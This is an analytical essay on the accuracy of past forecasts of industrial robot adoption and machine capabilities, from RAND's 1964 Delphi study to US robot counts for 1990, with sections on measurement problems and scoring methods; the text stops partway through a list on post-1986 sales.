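# How well past forecasts of robot and automation adoption held up

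## Industrial robots, and how forecasts of them can be scored

An industrial robot is a programmable mechanical arm that does factory work, such as welding car bodies, spraying paint or moving parts between machines. Factories began using them in the early 1960s, and engineers, economists and investors have tried to predict their spread almost from the start. Many of the predictions gave a number and a date, so they can be checked. Between 1980 and 1983, for example, American forecasters expected US factories to have between 50,000 and 150,000 robots by 1990. The actual figure, according to the Associated Press article *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race* (1991), was 37,000. The lowest forecast was about a third too high, and the highest was about four times the actual figure.

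How bad a miss that was depends partly on what counts as a robot and partly on where the 37,000 comes from.

### What an industrial robot is

The usual definition of an industrial robot today comes from the International Organization for Standardization. Müller (2025) uses it with small changes in *World Robotics 2025*, the statistical yearbook of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's world association. The machine must run from a program, not from an operator's joystick. It must be reprogrammable, so that a user can change its motions without physically altering it, and multipurpose, so that a user can adapt it to a different application. It must also be a manipulator, an arm of jointed or sliding segments, that moves in at least three directions or "axes". Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2021) note in *Tracking the Rise of Robots* that conveyors, elevators and knitting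 machines do not qualify, because they need an operator or cannot switch to other work. Robot counts therefore cover only one kind of automation and are not enough to score a forecast about automation in general.

Joseph Engelberger founded the first company to make industrial robots, Unimation of Danbury, Connecticut, around 1961. Its pioneer machine ran for 100,000 hours in a General Motors factory and is now in the Smithsonian Institution. *Human Resource Implications of Robotics* (Hunt and Hunt, 1983), a study for the Upjohn Institute, called the robots of the next two decades "dumb machines". Most of them could not see or feel. If a part arrived slightly out of place or the wrong way round, the robot failed and could not detect the failure. Robots were generally no faster than people, but they did not get tired. To program a robot that had to follow a smooth path, a worker usually moved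 its arm through the motions by hand while the machine recorded them. Most robots then repeated the same program over and over, so their owners made little use of the ability to reprogram them, which was their defining feature.

These limits determined which jobs early robots did. Spot welding, which joins sheets of metal by passing a strong current through them, suited robots well because a car plant made only a few body shapes and the assembly line could bring each one to the exact position needed. Robots also sprayed paint and loaded and unloaded other machines. Assembling products was much harder for an arm that could not tell whether a part had gone in, and in 1983 assembly robots were still mostly at the pilot stage.

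The United States invented the industrial robot but soon fell behind in using it. Hogge and Cutchin (1983), in *Competitive Position of U.S. Producers of Robotics in Domestic and World Markets*, a report for the U.S. International Trade Commission, put the number of robots outside the Communist countries at about 50,000 in 1982, with 64 percent in Japan and 14 percent in the United States. In the U.S. Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry*, officials blamed the slow American uptake partly on plentiful cheap labor and on old machinery that was hard to connect to robots. They also thought buyers had expected unrealistic productivity gains from early American models.

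### Who made the forecasts

Hunt and Hunt collected most of the serious American forecasts of the period, which came from many kinds of forecasters. Donald Smith and Richard Wilson ran a three-round Delphi survey, in which a panel of experts answers the same questions in each round and sees the group's answers in between. It had between 36 and 60 participants, up to 90 percent of them from companies that used robots. The Robot Institute of America, the US trade association, did its own survey. Two stock analysts, Laura Conigliaro of Prudential-Bache and Paul Aron of Daiwa Securities, forecast sales for investors. General Motors set out how many robots it planned to own and for which tasks. At Carnegie-Mellon University, Robert Ayres and Steven Miller asked 16 companies what share of the work in 32 occupations robots could take over. Government bodies mostly paid for forecasts or gathered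 them from industry. The Department of Transportation, for example, commissioned a study of car plants from the engineer William Tanner and a colleague, William Adolfson.

The forecasters had different information and incentives. Robot makers could see their own orders, but they also needed customers and investors to believe in the market. The General Motors figures were the purchasing plan of the largest American buyer, which is useful but not really a prediction. The forecasts also shared sources. Hunt and Hunt used the earlier forecasts as inputs to their own, and the companies on the expert panel belonged to the same small group of robot users that everyone else interviewed. The broad agreement among the forecasts for 1990 was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed.

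### Where the actual numbers come from

Each year the IFR asks nearly all the world's robot suppliers how many robots they have installed, by country, industry and task, and checks the answers against figures from national associations. Many suppliers know only how many they shipped, so the IFR accepts shipment figures instead. Müller explains that this can put a robot in the wrong country if a dealer re-exports it, or in the wrong year if it sits in a warehouse into the next year.

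The IFR estimates the operational stock (the number of robots in use) by adding up the last 12 years of installations. This assumes that every robot works for exactly 12 years and is then taken out of service. A country that installs 1,000 robots every year would have an estimated stock of 12,000, but if its robots actually last 15 years, it has 15,000 in use.

The assumed service life makes a large difference in the real figures too. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which published the world statistics with the IFR for many years, estimated a world stock of 848,000 robots at the end of 2004 with a 12-year life and 1,120,000 with a 15-year life. A forecast of one million for that date was therefore either 18 percent too high or 11 percent too low, and there is no way to be sure which. A pilot study that the two organizations ran with major manufacturers in 2000 suggested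 that 15 years was closer to the truth. But tax rules in Germany and the United States use five or six years, and Müller expects some of the newer low-cost robots to last less than five. The IFR keeps to 12 because it has no practical way to observe the real stock.

A forecast's score also depends on whether the forecaster meant robots in use or robots ever sold. In the 1980s the two totals were nearly the same, since few machines had worn out. By the end of 1998, according to *UN World Robot Statistics 1999*, suppliers had sold about 1,020,000 robots, but only about 720,000 were still working.

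The early national figures are rougher still. Estimates of the US robot stock in 1982 include 6,250 (Tani 1987, *International Comparisons of Industrial Robot Penetration*), 6,800 to 7,000 (Hunt and Hunt) and 7,232 (Hogge and Cutchin). Hunt and Hunt started with the trade association's count for 1981 and added a guess at 1982 sales, based on an analyst's estimate for the year before. They wrote that no one could be certain how many robots the country had.

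The Japanese figures have a different problem. Japan's robot association counted manual manipulators, which a person operates directly, and fixed-sequence machines, which go through one set series of motions. Neither met the American definition of a robot. Tani and the Trade Commission analysts both removed these machines and arrived at almost the same figure for 1982, about 31,900. Both used the association's data, so their agreement shows only that they made the same correction. Even after the correction, Japan had more than four times as many robots as the United States.

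Writers who did not correct for Japan's wider definition of a robot overstated its lead. Jurkat and colleagues warn that the IFR's Japanese figures before 2001 are too high because they include machines built for a single task. In 2005, UNECE was still explaining that Japan had just under half of the world's robots largely because it counted all types. A forecaster in the 1990s who started from the Japanese count could later look too optimistic only because statisticians had narrowed the definition.

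A few other flaws matter for particular kinds of forecast:

- Until 2010 the IFR's figures for the United States include Canada and Mexico, and before 2004 they cover only members of the American trade association.
- Between 1993 and 2004, suppliers and associations did not specify an industry for about 74 percent of the average country's robots. Forecasts of which industries would buy robots are therefore hard to check for those years, except in a handful of mostly European countries with good records.
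- Every robot counts as one, whatever it can do. A machine from 2019 may do the work of several from 1993.

None of this comes close to explaining a forecast that was four times too high, but it means a forecast that appears 10 or 20 percent too high or too low may have been accurate.

### Three ways to score a forecast

To see how the scoring works, suppose that in 2000 a trade association predicts that a country with 2,000 robots will have 10,000 by 2010, give or take 2,000. The country has 5,000 in 2010 and does not reach 10,000 until 2016.

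The forecast ratio is the forecast divided by the actual number. Here it is 10,000 / 5,000 = 2, and anything above 1 means the forecast was too high. The lag is how many years late the actual number reached the forecast level, in this case six. The last measure is whether the outcome fell inside the forecaster's range. The outcome of 5,000 fell outside the association's range of 8,000 to 12,000.

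The ratio and the lag can give very different impressions of the same mistake, depending on how fast the stock is growing. If it grows at a steady yearly rate *g*, then

lag = ln(forecast ratio) / ln(1 + *g*).

A forecast that is double the actual figure comes true about 14 years late if the market grows 5 percent a year, but less than two years late if it grows 47 percent a year. Tani estimated that robot density (robots in use relative to the number of manufacturing employees) grew by 47 percent a year in six large economies between 1974 and 1985. Tani also used this arithmetic to compare countries. American factories had less than a fifth of Japan's robot density over that period, which put them only about 4.3 years behind at that growth rate. In a young, fast-growing market, a forecast's error therefore looks worse as a ratio than as a lag, while in a slow-growing market it looks worse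 as a lag.

The ratio can also make a forecast look more accurate than it was, because it counts robots that were already installed. The imaginary country had 2,000 robots in 2000, and predicting those took no skill. The association expected 8,000 more and 3,000 came, so the ratio for the new robots alone is about 2.7. This matters a great deal in a mature market. The world stock grew by only about 3 percent in 1998, so a forecast of no change would have scored 0.97, close to perfect. A good ratio is therefore meaningful only if it is better than the ratio for a simple guess of that kind.

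The association could have passed the range test by predicting between 1,000 and 50,000 robots, but a range that wide would have been useless. Forecasters in this field also seldom said how likely the outcome was to fall inside their range. Hunt and Hunt took their limits from two scenarios for the American economy, one with slow growth of 2 percent a year and one with 3.5 percent, and deliberately left out a depression and a boom. An outcome outside their limits is a miss, but it doesn't show overconfidence in the way it would if they had claimed to be 90 percent sure the outcome would fall inside them.

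### Forecasts that people remember, and forecasts with no date

The robot forecasts that people remember from the early 1980s are probably the extreme ones, and Hunt and Hunt complained about several. Cetron and O'Toole, two writers on the future of work, expected as many as 1.5 million robot technicians in the United States by 1990, and *Newsweek* printed an estimate that 800,000 people would be building robots. Even the most optimistic industry experts at the time foresaw no more than 150,000 robots, so Cetron and O'Toole's figure would have meant ten technicians for each robot. The robot makers Hunt and Hunt interviewed deplored the "off-the-wall" numbers in the press. But those numbers made better stories, and Hunt and Hunt thought such hype had misled even the Secretary of Labor.

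There seems to be no study of how strongly this kind of survival bias affects the record on robots, but it would make the forecasters look worse than they were. Somebody who judged the period by its magazine covers would think they were hopeless, when the sober ones were wrong by much less. The safest remedy is to use lists drawn up before the outcome was known, and Hunt and Hunt's is one of the best. They left out the private market studies sold by firms such as Frost and Sullivan because they had not seen the originals, and they noted that these studies tended to be optimistic. Their table therefore probably makes the forecasters of 1983 look a little more cautious than they were.

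Other forecasts are hard to score because no outcome could prove them wrong. Ayres and Miller wrote that the robots of their day "could theoretically replace" about 1 million machine operators, and that later robots with simple sensing could replace 3 million. They added that this would take at least 20 years, and they thought it conceivable that robots would replace almost all factory operators by 2025. The number of robots in 1990 or 2000 can't test a claim about what is theoretically possible. Hunt and Hunt disliked the vagueness, and suspected that journalists had caused some of the alarm about robots by dropping the qualifications.

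Tanner and Adolfson handled the uncertainty more usefully. They gave four figures for the car industry in 1990, each with its own assumptions. The highest required the government to subsidize robots and help displaced workers retrain or move, so it would be unfair to hold that figure against them if the government did neither. They should be judged on the figure whose assumptions came closest to what happened. But a forecaster who attaches enough conditions is never wrong, and a forecast that holds only under conditions nobody expected was of little use to a planner in 1982. Claims like Ayres and Miller's should be tested separately, by whether a machine could do the job by the time they named, even if few companies had bought one.

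## When machines would be able to do the work

Before Ayres and Miller, computer scientists and engineers had been forecasting what machines would be able to do, and by when, since the 1950s. Most of the dates they gave have now passed.

### RAND's expert panels, 1964

The most methodical forecast of the 1960s came from the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that advised the US government. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) used the Delphi method to ask six panels of experts, including one on automation, about the next fifty years. They approached about 150 people for the whole study, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of those who answered were RAND employees or consultants.

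The panels answered four questionnaires, about two months apart. In the first, the experts listed developments they thought possible. In the second, they spread their probability for each development over a series of time periods, and Gordon and Helmer calculated the year by which each expert gave it a 50 percent chance of happening. In the third, Gordon and Helmer asked anyone who strongly disagreed with the group's answers to explain why. In the fourth, all the experts saw those reasons and could revise their dates. The experts never debated in person, because Gordon and Helmer did not want persuasive or famous members to sway the rest.

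The automation panel dated 25 developments. The result for each is a median date, with half the panel expecting the development earlier and half later, and a range that covers the middle half of the answers. Gordon and Helmer listed the developments in order of median date, so where the table below gives only an interval, the median lies between the medians of the dated items above and below it in their list.

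| Development | Median date | Middle half of answers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control that tracks every aircraft and predicts its path | 1974 | 1970–1977 | Computers tracked airliners by the late 1970s, but not every small aircraft |
| Machine translation with correct grammar | 1974 to 1979 | | Good enough for most everyday text only in the 2010s |
| Widespread automatic decisions by computer in industrial and national planning | 1979 | 1977–1997 | Computers informed planners, but people still decided |
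| Widespread robot services, such as refuse collection, housework and sewer inspection | 1979 to 1990 | | Robots vacuum some homes and inspect some sewers, but people still do most of this work |
| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests printed in English | 1990 | 1984–2000 | Not before the 2020s |
| Automated highways and car autopilots | 1990 to 2010 | | Driverless taxis in a few cities from about 2020 |
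| A direct link between brain and computer that extends human intelligence | 2010 | 1985–2600 | Experimental implants, mainly for paralyzed patients |

Bauman (2020) judged the study more favorably in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short article on RAND's website. Bauman wrote that many of the predictions had come true, citing language translators and grammar assistants. That is right if timing is ignored, but the panel expected good translation in the 1970s, and it arrived about forty years late.

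The experts could have known better about translation, because the field was already in trouble. In 1966, an American advisory committee reported that nobody could yet translate general scientific text by machine and that there was no immediate prospect of it, according to *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016), a history written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The US government then canceled its funding for translation projects.

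The last round of questions made the panel more confident and less accurate on the IQ item. The item began as a vague idea about computers becoming the most significant intelligence on earth, which Gordon and Helmer reworded as a test that a machine could pass or fail. In the third round the median answer was 1995, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. In the fourth the median moved to 1990 and the range shrank to 1984 to 2000. Machines that could read such a test, including its diagrams, and answer it well came in the 2020s, so the third-round range was about right and the fourth-round range was too early. Agreement grew in most of the study, and the range for a typical repeated question shrank to about five-eighths of its original width. Gordon and Helmer did not treat this as evidence that the dates were right.

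A median may be too strict a test, since an expert who gives an event even odds by 1990 expects to be wrong half the time. Gordon and Helmer also asked for the year by which the experts were 90 percent sure. It was typically 1.8 times as far away, so something with even odds in ten years was 90 percent likely in eighteen. By that rule, the panel would have been 90 percent sure of having its IQ machine by about 2011 and good machine translation by 1991 at the latest. Both dates were still too early by a decade or more.

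Gordon and Helmer admitted that they had asked for a single date for things that develop gradually, which makes some of the other items hard to score. "Widespread" robot services, for example, could mean a robot in one home in twenty or in most homes.

### Simon's twenty years

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date the sentence to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980, or 1985 at the latest. In late 2026 there is still a great deal of work, especially manual work, that no machine can do.

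Muehlhauser thinks that people exaggerate Simon's claim. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, including some manual work in rough surroundings, driving earth-moving equipment, and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore finds it unclear whether Simon meant anything like human-level machine intelligence.

This defense seems only half right. Simon was using the economists' doctrine of comparative advantage, which explains how two parties divide work even when one of them could do all of it. Someone who believed machines would soon be able to do everything could still predict which jobs people would have. So the context does not weaken Simon's claim about capability, which was wrong by more than forty years, but it does show that he had a good idea of which kinds of work would be hardest to automate.

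In 1957, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after the prediction.

Other computer scientists were more cautious than the famous quotations suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American researchers, 27 percent expected computers with the intelligence of a human adult within 20 years, 32 percent expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent thought they would take more than 50 years. Nobody had built such a computer by 2022, so the largest group was right. People still quote Simon but have mostly forgotten the survey, and the same survival bias distorts memories of the robot forecasts of the early 1980s.

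### The automatic factory by 1985

Forecasts limited to factories might be expected to do better, since the experts knew the machines and the customers. In the early 1970s CIRP, the international research body for production engineering, ran a Delphi survey on the future of manufacturing. M. E. Merchant of Cincinnati Milacron, an American machine-tool maker, reported the results in 1975. Baudin (2020), in *A 1975 Technology Forecast*, quotes Merchant's summary. The panel reached good agreement on 94 developments, and 24 of them pointed to a fully automatic, computer-run factory well before the year 2000. Merchant picked out three median dates:

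- By 1980, software that automates and optimizes every step in making a part would be in wide use.
- By 1985, complete plants would run under full automatic control from a central computer.
- By 1990, more than half of new machine tools would go into linked systems, with automatic handling of parts between stations, instead of standing alone.

None of this happened on time. A few companies built showpieces in the 1980s, such as the Japanese firm Fanuc's plant near Mount Fuji, where machines ran through the night with hardly any staff. But in 1990 most customers still bought stand-alone machine tools, and linked systems were a small part of the market.

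Baudin criticizes the forecast's picture of the technology as well as its dates. The panel imagined one central computer controlling everything, but by 1975 factories were already moving control from large computers to small ones next to the machines. Baudin also thinks that Merchant, who worked for a machine-tool company, treated metalworking as if it were all of manufacturing. Car and aircraft makers use most of the machine tools, and many other industries hardly need them.

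A panel of robot specialists was far more cautious two years later. In 1977 it expected 4 percent of new robots to be part of integrated computer-run systems in 1980, 10 percent in 1985 and 17 percent in 1990. Robots and machine tools are different products, so the figures are not directly comparable. But moving parts between machine tools is a typical robot job, so if half of all new machine tools worked in linked systems, many more than 17 percent of new robots probably would too.

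The 1977 panel also explained the slow progress. Companies were still designing new machine-tool shops around people, so adding a robot later meant paying to rebuild the workstation, which made the robot hard to justify.

### Sensors for robots: the 1977 workshop

The panel was part of a workshop that the National Bureau of Standards, the US government's measurement laboratory, held with the Robot Institute of America in Williamsburg, Virginia, in July 1977. Evans, Albus and Barbera (1978) published the results in *NBS/RIA Robotics Research Workshop*. The 31 participants included Engelberger of Unimation, engineers from Ford, General Motors and Boeing, and most of the leading American robot researchers. They answered a questionnaire before they came, received the results on the first evening, discussed them the next day and then answered again. This was quicker than RAND's method but lost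 one of its main safeguards, because the participants argued about the answers in the same room.

The participants gave most attention to sensors, which would let a robot cope with a part that was slightly out of place. A car maker that bought a spot-welding robot for $60,000 to $65,000 paid another $20,000 to $25,000 for equipment to position the work exactly. Most parts already arrived within an inch and 20 degrees of where they should be. A camera that could find an edge or a hole would be enough to correct an error of that size and would replace much of the positioning equipment. They ranked this "simple vision" as their first research priority.

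The table gives their dates for six kinds of sensor. "Force" sensors measure the push on the robot's hand. The range in brackets covers the middle half of the answers. The last two columns come from a second workshop that the National Bureau of Standards held in November 1979, also with 31 participants, eight of whom had attended the first.

| Sensor | First on sale (1977 forecast) | On half of new robots (1977 forecast) | First on sale at an acceptable price (1979 forecast) | Share of robots shipped in 1985 (1979 forecast) |
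|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch | 1977 (1977–1978) | 1983 (1980–1985) | 1980 | 38% |
| Force along one axis | 1979 (1977–1980) | 1986 (1982–1990) | 1980 | 19% |
| Force along several axes | 1981 (1980–1982) | 1988 (1987–never) | 1983 | 11% |
| Proximity (detects a part without contact) | 1978 (1977–1979) | 1986 (1985–never) | 1980 | 22% |
| Simple vision (finds edges, holes and corners) | 1978 (1977–1979) | 1990 (1985–2000) | 1981 | 18% |
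| Complex vision (recognizes shapes) | 1983 (1982–1985) | 1993 (1990–never) | 1984 | 10% |

Evans and colleagues describe the main dates as averages, whereas RAND used medians. This is a problem for the third column, because an answer of "never" can't be averaged. They do not explain what they did with those answers. If they left them out, the dates for widespread use are earlier than the panel as a whole expected.

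The forecasts of first sale were a little early. By November 1979, the dates forecast in 1977 for touch, proximity and simple vision had all passed, but the second panel still expected all three in the future. The expected date of first sale had moved later by an average of two years, almost as long as the time between the workshops. Part of the change came from the question, which required the second panel to assume a price that users could justify. One participant in 1979 objected that cheap touch and proximity sensors were already on the market. Ignoring price, the first panel was probably right about touch and no more than two or three years off on simple vision, which several American firms were selling by the early 1980s.

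The forecasts of widespread use failed badly. The first panel expected half of the robots shipped in 1983 to have touch sensors, but that year Hunt and Hunt described most robots as unable to see or feel. Half of new robots were supposed to have vision by 1990, when it was still unusual. These forecasts cannot be scored exactly because robot statistics do not record which sensors a machine has.

Individual forecasters were sometimes bolder than the panel. Charles Rosen, who led robot vision research at the Stanford Research Institute, predicted that vision techniques would be applicable to most major areas of automation by 1982. His group had shown that a camera and a small computer could recognize single parts on a moving conveyor. But he also said that nobody could yet buy a complete system off the shelf, and that engineers had to rebuild the hardware and software for each new task. The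 1979 participants still complained about this gap between laboratories and suppliers, and expected neither robot makers nor vision companies to be eager to take responsibility for a whole system.

Sometimes a cheaper device removed the need for a sensor. James Nevins's group at the Draper Laboratory in Massachusetts studied the forces involved in putting a peg into a tight hole and built a springy wrist that let the peg shift sideways when it met resistance, so the robot didn't have to sense which way the peg was jamming. With this wrist and no force sensor, a robot could put a bearing into a hole with less than a thousandth of an inch to spare in a fifth of a second. One participant concluded that multi-axis force sensors were unnecessary. A panel that asks when a sensor will spread can easily miss this kind of change, because robots can start doing the job even if the sensor doesn't sell.

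### Picking loose parts from a bin

The workshop also produced a clear forecast about bin picking. Factories usually drop finished parts into a bin and carry the bin to the next machine. A person can reach in and take one out without thinking. Kurt Landsberg of the aluminum company Alcoa called this a "classic problem" for robots, and thought a solution would be worth $10,000 to $15,000 as an addition to a robot system.

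John Birk of the University of Rhode Island, whose group was working on robots that pick parts out of bins, explained why the task is difficult. A part can lie at any position and angle, so the robot has to work out three coordinates and three rotations from an image. It must then find a way to grip the part without hitting the others. The part may also turn as the robot grips it, so the robot has to check how it is holding the part before loading it into a machine.

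Birk planned to have an experimental system working by August 1978. The group predicted that within five years, by about 1982, picking parts directly from bins would be economically competitive for several industrial uses. Other participants were more doubtful. The assembly group judged bin picking uneconomical, and the machine-loading group believed it needed complex vision, which would not be available soon at an acceptable cost. They suggested tipping the parts onto a flat surface first. Most parts can come to rest in only a few ways, so simple vision would then be enough. Others pointed out that a part's exact position is always known while it is in a machine tool, and that factories lose this information by dropping the part in a bin.

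By 1979 the forecast no longer included a date. Birk chaired the second workshop's group on bin picking, which expected bin-picking robots to start with slow jobs and then handle more kinds of parts at higher speeds.

The forecast was too early by at least two decades. Robot makers began selling camera systems that could find jumbled parts in a bin in the 2000s, mostly for rigid metal parts of a known shape. Mixed goods took longer. At the first Amazon Picking Challenge, in May 2015, robots had to take listed items off a warehouse shelf. The winning robot, from the Technical University of Berlin, picked ten of its twelve items in twenty minutes, far too slow for a real warehouse. In May 2025 Amazon announced Vulcan, a robot with touch sensors, and said it could handle about three-quarters of the kinds of item in its warehouses at roughly the speed of its staff. There does not seem to be a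 reliable date for when bin picking first paid for itself in ordinary factories.

### Driving in traffic

Some forecasters instead underestimated what machines would be able to do. The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued in *The New Division of Labor* (2004) that computers would take over work that people could write down as rules. Their example of work that would be hard to automate was a truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic. The driver judges the speed and intentions of other people from a stream of sights and sounds, but could not explain exactly how. Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anybody discovering the rules for this.

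Forecasters who doubted in 2004 that computers would soon be able to drive had good evidence at the time. In March of that year, the US military research agency DARPA held a desert race for driverless vehicles over a course of about 140 miles with no traffic, and none of the vehicles completed even eight miles. But in October 2010 Google announced that its self-driving cars had covered 140,000 miles on public roads, with a person in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

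Driverless taxis are now an ordinary service in several American cities. Fortune (November 2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, reported that Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, gives more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Waymo found that, over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers in similar conditions. City driving is full of left turns across traffic, so the original example no longer holds.

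Self-driving cars can still fail in unusual situations, where a driver has to understand what other people are doing and why. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a closed construction area and one tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year. Levy and Murnane had something close to this difficulty in mind, but they wrongly assumed that somebody would have to write down the rules. Engineers instead trained computers on large numbers of examples, and the computers picked up patterns that nobody had stated.

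RAND's automation panel did better on this question in 1964, forty years before Levy and Murnane, when it predicted that automated highways and car autopilots would arrive between 1990 and 2010. That was ten to thirty years too early, but the panel at least expected them to come. The two errors are hard to compare directly because Levy and Murnane gave no date.

### First sale and widespread use

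Panels seem to have predicted first sale better than widespread use when a working version already existed. Simple vision was running in the Stanford laboratory in 1977, and the panel's date for its first sale was only a few years early, while its date for use on half of new robots was wrong by much more. For broad abilities that nobody had demonstrated, such as translating ordinary text or doing well on an IQ test, even the first working version came decades later than forecast. Bin picking was in between. Birk's group had solved parts of the problem in 1977 and expected to combine them in a year, but it took at least twenty more years to produce a product people would buy.

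First sale is also an easier milestone to reach than use on half of new robots. It requires only one company to offer the product, almost regardless of how well it works or how many customers it finds. Use on half of new robots requires thousands of buyers to decide that the sensor is worth its price in their own factories. Driverless cars show how large the gap between first sale and widespread use can be. Waymo's 270 million miles are less than one ten-thousandth of the distance Americans drive in a year.

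The 1977 panel knew that widespread use was harder to predict. For simple vision, the middle half of the answers spanned two years for first sale and fifteen for widespread use. For three of the six sensors, at least a quarter of the participants thought that half of new robots would never have one. One participant complained about the "bland consensus" and suspected that few of the others had tried the jobs they were discussing. The panel forecast that half of new robots would use programs written away from the machine by 1992, but another participant doubted this would happen in the foreseeable future because it would not be cost-effective.

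The panel also contradicted itself. It expected half of the robots shipped in 1990 to have simple vision, but when asked about control systems, it expected only 23 percent to have controls advanced enough to make full use of sensors. A camera is of little use to a robot that can't adjust its movements to what the camera detects. The lower figure was probably closer to the truth, and nobody at the workshop seems to have compared the two.

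## How many robots the United States would have by 1990

The engineers at Williamsburg mostly forecast what robots would be able to do. Investors and robot makers also wanted to know how many robots American factories would buy. Hunt and Hunt compared five other forecasts for 1990 with their own, and all six were too high.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Robots in use in 1990 | Forecast ratio | Yearly growth needed after 1982 | Years late |
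|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Engelberger, Unimation | 1980 | 150,000 | 4.1 | 47% | 14 |
| Paul Aron, Daiwa Securities | 1981 | 94,000–95,000 | 2.5–2.6 | 38% | 10 |
| Robot Institute of America | 1981 | 75,000–100,000 | 2.0–2.7 | 35–39% | 7–10 |
| Laura Conigliaro, Prudential-Bache | 1982 | 122,000 | 3.3 | 43% | 12 |
| University of Michigan and Society of Manufacturing Engineers (Delphi survey) | 1982 | 150,000 | 4.1 | 47% | 14 |
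| Hunt and Hunt | 1983 | 50,000–100,000 | 1.4–2.7 | 28–39% | 3–10 |
| Actual | | 37,000 | | 23% | |

The growth column starts from Hunt and Hunt's own estimate of about 7,000 robots at the end of 1982. The Associated Press printed the 37,000 figure in September 1991, so it may include some robots installed that year. If it does, the ratios slightly understate how far off the forecasts were.

The Delphi figure is the least reliable in the table. The panel forecast sales of nearly $2 billion a year by 1990 or 1991, which Hunt and Hunt had to convert into a number of robots. The panel expected 40 percent of robots to go into larger systems, where the robot would be only 30 percent of the cost. Nearly half of the $2 billion would therefore pay for other equipment, and the remaining $1 billion, at $30,000 per robot, would buy 33,333 robots a year. But if annual sales grew by 45 percent a year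 to reach that number, as the panel's figures imply, they would total only about 107,000 robots. Hunt and Hunt wrote "well over 100,000" in their text and 150,000 in their table. With the lower total, the forecast ratio would be 2.9 instead of 4.1.

Four of the forecasts came from people who had discussed the subject together. The Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress, published *Exploratory Workshop on the Social Impacts of Robotics* in 1982. It lists 20 participants at a July 1981 meeting, including Engelberger, Aron, Conigliaro and Bernard Sallott of the Robot Institute of America. The group generally agreed that many kinds of workplace would use robots heavily by the end of the decade.

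### What a few points of growth do

Over eight years, a small difference in the growth rate makes a large difference in the total. Hunt and Hunt illustrated this using Engelberger's expected growth of 35 percent a year. If 6,800 robots grow by 30 percent a year, there are 55,470 after eight years. At 40 percent there are 100,354, nearly twice as many. A growth forecast for a new industry can easily be off by five points in either direction.

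The number of robots in use grew by about 23 percent a year, from 7,000 to roughly 37,000 in eight years. Hunt and Hunt's range required growth of 28 to 39 percent a year, which was 5 to 16 percentage points too high. The forecasts by Engelberger and the Delphi panel required about 47 percent, which was 24 points too high.

The lags depend on how fast the stock grew after 1990. In late 1994 the trade association estimated that 53,000 robots were at work in the United States, according to WardsAuto, a car-industry publication. Its estimate for 2005 was 158,000, according to the manufacturing magazine Assembly. Both figures fit growth of about 10 percent a year from 1990. At that rate the stock would have passed 50,000 in early 1994, 100,000 in about 2001 and 150,000 in 2005. The real dates probably differ by a year or so, because orders boomed until 1999 and then fell for a while. If the association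 counted some worn-out robots, the lags were longer.

Jeff Burnstein, who joined the trade association in 1983, gave a similar account in *That Was Then* (LaWell, 2017), a short interview for IndustryWeek. By this account, the industry reached the expected level of use only in 2005, after almost two decades of stagnation and false starts. LaWell dates the expected level to the early 1980s, but the only forecasts near 158,000 were for 1990.

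The lags would have been much shorter if growth had stayed at 23 percent a year. The stock would then have reached 150,000 less than seven years late, rather than 14 years late.

### Sales rose faster than expected, then collapsed

Evans and colleagues reported that participants in the 1977 Williamsburg workshop also expected American suppliers to ship 1,300 robots in 1980, 3,300 in 1985 and 12,200 in 1990. One participant objected that all past estimates had been far too high and that these still were, because the economics of robots were not improving fast enough.

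The panel's forecast was about right for 1980 but much too low for 1985. Hogge and Cutchin counted 808 robots shipped by American makers to domestic customers in 1980, while Conigliaro estimated total sales at 1,450. *Robots* (1987), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago newsletter, gives the yearly figures from the trade association and the Census Bureau.

| Year | Trade association: robots shipped | Value | Census Bureau: robots shipped | Value |
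|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 3,060 | $194 million | | |
| 1984 | 5,137 | $333 million | 6,534 | $226 million |
| 1985 | 6,209 | $443 million | 5,466 | $276 million |
| 1986 | 6,219 | $441 million | 6,150 | $251 million |

By either count, 1985 sales were at least 65 percent above the forecast and also exceeded the panel's upper quartile of 5,000. The participant who thought the estimates were too high was wrong about 1985.

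Tech Monitor reported in 1987 that the trade association's sales figures had fallen from 6,748 robots worth $483.2 million in 1985 to 5,713 worth $363.8 million in 1986. The Associated Press put 1985 orders at $388 million. The figures seem to differ mostly because the sources counted different things.

The Census figures appear to cover only robots made in the United States. For 1984, the U.S. Commerce Department gives $225.5 million for American-made shipments, which matches the Census figure, and $88.4 million for imports. The total, $314 million, is close to the association's $333 million. For 1985, the association's total was $167 million higher than the Census figure. The Chicago Fed estimated that the country imported 40 percent of its robots, which is enough to account for most of the difference. Despite its lower dollar total, the Census Bureau counted more robots than the association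 did in 1984, possibly because it included the small, cheap machines that schools used for teaching.

The sales that Tech Monitor reported are probably orders, and the Chicago Fed's figures are deliveries. The two series have nearly the same total for 1985 and 1986 combined, 12,461 against 12,428 robots. Robot makers filled some 1985 orders in 1986, so deliveries stayed level that year while new orders fell 15 percent. This does not explain the $388 million that the Associated Press gave for 1985 and compared with a record $517.4 million in 1990, a rise of 33 percent. "1985" may be a misprint for 1989, because a one-year comparison would be more natural.

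After 1986 the unit figures are fragmentary:

- The association feared that sales would fall by another 30 percent in 1987, which would have meant about 4,000 robots.
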